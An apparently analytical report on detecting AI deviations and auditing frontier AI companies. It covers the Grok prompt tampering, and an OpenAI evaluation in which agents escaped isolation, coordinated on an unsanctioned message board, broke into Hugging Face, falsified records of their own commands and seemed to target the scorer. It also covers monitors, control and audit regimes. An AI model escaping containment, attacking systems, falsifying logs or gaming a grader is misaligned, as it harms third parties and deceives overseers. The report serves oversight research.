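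Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. On Thursday night xAI said in a post quoted by Gizmodo that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

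The best signal in this case was the prompt itself. Because a prompt is text, a program can compare its hash with that of the approved version every minute and raise an alarm at any difference, without anyone having to judge Grok's answers. A team that can't edit the prompt should control the program, since a person who can bypass one control may be able to bypass another.

xAI also had an earlier warning. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for another incident in February. An audit in March that tried to change the prompt without permission might have exposed the weakness two months before it mattered. This is the one case of the four in which an extra audit, triggered by an incident, would probably have prevented the next one.

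After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised more checks. Outsiders can read the prompts but can't confirm that they are the ones in use. They also have to rely on xAI's account of what caused the incident. According to The Decoder, the company did not clarify whether Grok's comments questioning the number of Holocaust victims came from the same change, so the deviation may have lasted longer than a few hours.

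### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious of the four incidents began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents ran with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

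Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it was not due for a release check. OpenAI already used monitors that read agents' reasoning, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors were not running on these evaluations. Other warnings reached people, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

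| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who later handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
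| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal software service had been under unauthorised control | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began to stop the evaluations and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

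The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected them itself, using AI models that separate real signals from noise in its security data. OpenAI discovered its own part almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

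OpenAI received three warnings in the seven weeks before the break-in but did not respond in proportion to them, so more frequent checks would not have helped much. The staff who investigated in June knew about the message board, yet OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders of the July response. On 5 July the company repaired the software that the agents had exploited, then restarted the evaluations without understanding why the agents were behaving this way. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it fixed a data feed without checking whether the feed had caused it to miss patients.

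OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company tuned the monitoring used in its retrospective review to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident, so success on these records is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June a person received an alert and let the evaluation continue.

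Under a new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity when the most severe alerts arrive, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, responders who were in doubt tended to let the activity continue. The new rule leads to more interruptions. If a pause costs $20,000 and one severe alert in 100 is real, OpenAI would spend about $2 million on pauses for each real deviation it stopped, which is cheap if the alternative is another break-in.

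Risk-based sampling could have helped too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. A reviewer with time to read only a few transcripts should have started with those from the unsolved tasks.

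### Reconstructing the July incident

OpenAI invited outsiders from two AI safety organisations, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

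There was far more evidence than three people could read. The message board held 1.2 million entries, which the investigators' software assembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to read them all.

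The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, or $57,000 for each of the seven days they studied, excluding salaries. Few auditors could afford this routinely, but it would be a reasonable expense after a serious incident.

The AI reviewers were often unreliable, as earlier tests of such reviewers suggested. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers together wrote well over 1,000 pages, which were hard to check because the underlying messages made little sense out of context. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any.

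They could check some things without trusting the reviewers' interpretation. To test whether their transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found that agents had deliberately falsified some records of their own commands. All the falsified records they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an auditor can't assume that an agent's log is accurate just because it is detailed.

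The outside investigation added detail and also changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but expected that the scorer might reject them. If this is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the motive.

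OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation among the questions the agreement left out. The account of the missed warnings in May, June and July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

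Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to a model with downloadable weights and finished the analysis in hours. Wijk and colleagues hit similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them. An auditor who expects to investigate agents should arrange access to a model that can analyse such records before an incident occurs.

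### A pause in training

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that after the break-in it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It said it had used the pause to strengthen the security of its research systems and test them with simulated attacks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones and collected more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as their developers intend.

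OpenAI released GPT-4o despite some people's doubts, with a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. In August 2026, by contrast, it treated missing evidence as a reason to pause, and accepted significant costs and delays to its research. It also announced stricter alignment requirements, citing the July incident and the capabilities of its coming Astra model. The pause followed a break-in rather than a failed test, so it is little evidence that OpenAI's pre-release checks would catch a deviation.

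A check before release protects customers but comes too late to protect the company's own systems, where the model may already have been running for weeks. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face never had a release date. OpenAI now says it will test alignment throughout a model's life, including for models that only its staff use.

### Comparing the delays

| Case | Began | First signal | Detection delay | Further time until stopped |
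|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease, before release | 3 days | About 2 days |
| Claude, wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Users' complaints in early August | About 3 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Users' complaints | Up to 8 days | None; reversed on 2 September |
| Claude, missing words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Users' complaints | Up to 10 days | Up to 8 days, depending on the model |
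| Grok prompt | 14 May 2025 | Users' posts on X | Less than a day | Hours |
| OpenAI's agents, at OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | A team's observation in late May | 69 days | Hours for the evaluations; 5 days for the main model |
| The same agents, at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Automated security alerts | About 2 days at most | By 13 July |

The 69 days run from the agents' first message on the board to the day OpenAI understood what they had done. If discovery means the first time any employee saw the behaviour, the delay was two weeks. An auditor should record both dates, because the first two weeks depended on monitoring and the other 55 days on how warnings travelled through the company. An auditor can test how warnings travel with little effort by planting a harmless alert and timing how long it takes to reach someone authorised to stop the run.

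A longer delay doesn't always mean more harm. In its first 24 days, Claude's routing fault misdirected about as many requests as a fault affecting every request would have in five hours. The problem with the GPT-4o update took only three days to detect, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Obvious deviations also tend to be found quickly even when monitoring is poor. Anyone could see that Grok's answer about baseball was wrong, while a programmer who got a slightly worse answer from Claude had nothing to compare it with.

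### Why published incidents are a biased sample

Companies rarely publish reports on deviations they caught within an hour. They write long reports when customers have complained, journalists have asked questions or another company has been attacked. The average published delay therefore usually overstates how long companies take to catch the deviations they find.

Suppose a company finds 100 deviations in a year, 90 of them after one day and ten after 30 days. The true average delay is 3.9 days. If it publishes five of the slow cases and two of the fast ones, a reader who averages the published cases gets about 22 days.

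Published cases leave out the shortest delays, but they also leave out deviations that nobody has found yet, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. After the break-in, OpenAI searched old training records and discovered that agents had sometimes communicated through improvised channels during training as well. Without the break-in, it might never have searched those records.

Openness also affects the sample, because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes the result will appear to have more failures than one that does neither. Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

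These four incidents can show how detection fails, but an auditor would need a complete log to estimate how often it does. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such a log would be most useful if it included deviations that a company caught early, and recorded when each deviation began, when someone first noticed a sign of it, and when it stopped.

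## Continuing outside audits of frontier AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies that had them. An auditor already working inside a company can check the company's account and may notice a deviation before it becomes an incident. During 2026, several AI companies began giving outside evaluators access for weeks or months at a time. How much the results can be trusted depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and who controls what they publish.

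### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. The level describes how confident the auditors can be in their conclusions, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Would probably miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
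| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an online interface (API) and a little internal information about one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| 2: moderate | Months or more; internal documents, sample logs, staff interviews, deeper access to key systems | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
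| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

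The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose a company says it tested a model's hacking ability before release and found it below the company's limit. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts this statement and runs some separate tests. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads the records of the release decision. At level 3, the auditor follows that decision as it happens. At level 4, the auditor also checks records of computing use to rule out a more dangerous version that the company never mentioned.

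In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, with access close to level 1. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on trends from earlier models and limited information from Anthropic.

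An accurate audit of one model can also lead to wrong conclusions about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms of it. Auditors may examine a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one, or test settings that the company later changes. They may approve individual components that are dangerous in combination. They may also find the customer-facing service secure when a thief could easily copy the model from a research server. For example, an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

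METR tried a wider scope in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release.

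### Certificates that lose their validity

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors downgrade certificates after material changes. For this to work, each certificate has to list the conditions it depends on and state which changes to them are material, meaning large enough to require a new review. There are precedents in other industries, such as aviation, where a company must ask for an amendment to its approval if it makes changes that mean it no longer meets the requirements.

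Deciding which changes are material is difficult when a system changes all the time. Suppose a company updates its model every week and a review takes two weeks. If every update suspended the certificate until a review was finished, the certificate would never be valid. If only a new version number suspended it, the company could rewrite the prompt, loosen the filters and add tools while keeping its certificate.

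One solution is to run automatic tests after every update and call in the auditors only when a result differs from the originally audited system's by more than a set margin. If five of 50 updates a year exceeded the margin and each review took two weeks, the certificate would be under review for ten weeks of the year. But someone still has to choose the margin, and there is no agreed figure.

Companies can also define in advance which changes do not matter. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This resembles the planned changes that the FDA authorises for medical devices, and it has the same weakness if the scope is vague. METR (2026) promised to update its review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, if the final public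 version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. This rightly lets the reviewer decide which changes are material, but the promise covered changes to Anthropic's report, not to the model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar commitment but did not commit to an ongoing arrangement. The paper calls this arrangement an embedded assessment. The evaluators normally work in the company's offices, where they can use its internal systems, read its documents and question its staff.

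The main argument for ongoing outside audits is that some risks can't be seen through an API. A tester with only API access can find out whether a model will try to disable a monitor, but not whether the monitor covers every agent, whether its alerts reach a person, or whether that person is allowed to stop the run. Those checks require internal access. Evaluators who already know the systems can also start work sooner after an incident. Sensitive material can stay on the company's premises, which may be safer than sending it to the evaluators.

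There is some evidence that this kind of auditing works. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The investigation at OpenAI that summer was the second such assessment. Its evaluators worked on site but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure.

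Supporters often cite nuclear power and banking, where inspectors and examiners also work on site. Both industries show that a company can admit outsiders to sensitive operations and still function. The comparison is much weaker on authority, because nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for governments and the law requires companies to admit them, whereas an AI company that invites an evaluator can withdraw the invitation.

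Embedded evaluators also create new risks:

- **Security.** They will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, supervising their work, limiting what they take away and restricting which jobs they may accept afterwards.
- **Independence.** People who share an office with a safety team for months may become reluctant to embarrass it. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each replacement would have to learn the systems again.
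- **Budget.** The March pilot took three person-weeks. Six people working full time for a year would take about 300, and the employees they question would lose time as well.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. If the company refuses a request for information, it should give the evaluators its reasons. The evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and serious unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary substitute.

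Anthropic's arrangement meets part of this standard. In October, the company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

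### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's most informative review so far came just after that announcement, but under older and more restrictive terms. It covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, which argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. The section first claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that the known misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment has very probably not gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger.

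On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Of the four levels, it does not meet even level 1, which includes independent tests of the model.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

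This reasoning limits how long METR's verdict can last. The verdict depends mainly on the finding that the model is too weak to do much damage, which applies only until the company builds a stronger one, whereas a finding that safeguards work might still hold for a somewhat more capable model. Building more capable models is Anthropic's normal work, and its own report warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

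Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At twice the pace, an audit conclusion that relies on a model's limited ability would hold for about three months instead of six.

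In the longer study, METR also examined another section of the same risk report, with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with a written threshold and extensive internal data, the evaluators could not say for certain whether a model had crossed it. Disputes over material changes will probably be harder to settle where no threshold exists.

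Better access did not mean the public saw more evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR says the company's comments did not change the review's conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

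METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access should reach its own conclusions before seeing METR's. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests repeating audits in this way to check the quality of auditors' work.

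### What state law and the White House Accord require

All of METR's work at Anthropic was voluntary. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the relevant section of the law. That section also requires them to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

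This improves on the quarterly summaries that companies write themselves under California's SB 53, because an outsider has to examine the company every year. But an auditor can only enforce requirements specific enough to break. *Frontier AI Auditing* observed in January that existing laws contained few substantive standards and mostly required companies to have policies of some kind.

In their published frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". A company that skipped outside evaluation for a year could argue that it had kept any of these promises. If it had instead promised an outside test of every model before staff could use it, an auditor could find a breach by comparing the date of each test with the date staff got access.

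The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Its four commitments originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
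|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

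The first three deadlines came four weeks after the announcement. A company can sign a contract in that time, but a short level 1 audit takes about four weeks, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before there is much to audit, because the minimum standards are due a month after they are hired.

Hiring an external auditor could mean a few weeks of tests through an API or a permanent team with access to everything. The permanent team costs at least ten times as much. When companies announce their auditors, readers should therefore look for the auditor's level of access, contract length and right to publish, which are much more informative than its name.

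### Whether there are enough independent auditors

Demand for auditors will rise suddenly, but few are available. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialist organisations employed a few hundred people full time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. If each of the six companies in the Accord took in a six-person team, like the one at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 people in total, which might be as many as METR employs.

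Large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff quickly, but most of those staff have never tested a frontier model for deception. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, cited by EconoTimes, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a lead auditor hire specialists for particular subjects and take responsibility for the whole result. It also proposes accreditation and extra training for academic researchers. Such programmes take time, so in early 2027 the choice may be between a few thorough audits and many shallow ones. As with a hospital's models, the thorough audits should go where they would reduce the most harm.

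Legal risk may further reduce the supply of auditors. An auditor paid $1 million could face a lawsuit over a report that lowered a company's market value by billions of dollars, so small firms might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

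METR's October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. METR called the company's report far from adequate at a time when Anthropic could have blocked publication. This evidence is limited because outsiders would not know about a review that a company had blocked. The objection about authority is stronger. Even the new terms, which remove the veto, depend on Anthropic's continued consent, and an evaluator who wants access to next year's models has a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

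Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. More staff would not solve this problem. Companies also seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Cotra writes in a personal capacity and still considers outside evaluation valuable.

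No specification yet states how much misalignment is acceptable or how to measure it, so METR's October verdict was an expert opinion on an argument, not an audit in the strict sense. But outside auditors can already check some narrower claims, such as whether a monitor covers all internal agents, whether staff answer severe alerts within the promised time, and whether the model in use is the one the company tested. They could start with these while researchers work on better measures of misalignment.

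### Who should pay the auditors

Evaluation organisations currently rely on donations and fees from AI companies. Fees are the more obvious threat to independence, because an auditor that a company chooses and pays may soften a report to win the next contract, even if the current fee does not depend on the result.

Financial auditors treat a client as a potential threat to their independence when it provides more than about 10% or 15% of their annual fees. That rule is hard to apply to an industry with so few companies. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its income from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other work.

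Auditors who refuse payment from a company still face some pressure from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for the 11-week study, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR still needed the company's permission to be there. Relying on donations also limits how many such studies an organisation can afford.

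Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer that covers an AI company's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, because it loses money if the estimate is too low. However, it has little reason to pay for information about a catastrophe that its policy excludes, or one so large that it would bankrupt the insurer. Insurance is therefore a better source of money for audits of ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, than for audits of catastrophic risks.

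An industry levy suits the larger risks better. If the six companies each paid $5 million a year into a common fund, the $30 million could pay for one level 3 audit of each company, assuming that "several million dollars" means about five. A regulator or independent body would choose the auditors, so no company could reward a favourable report with another contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists a levy as one of several options and does not choose between them, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Auditors would also need a legal right of access, because even with secure funding they cannot audit a company that refuses access.
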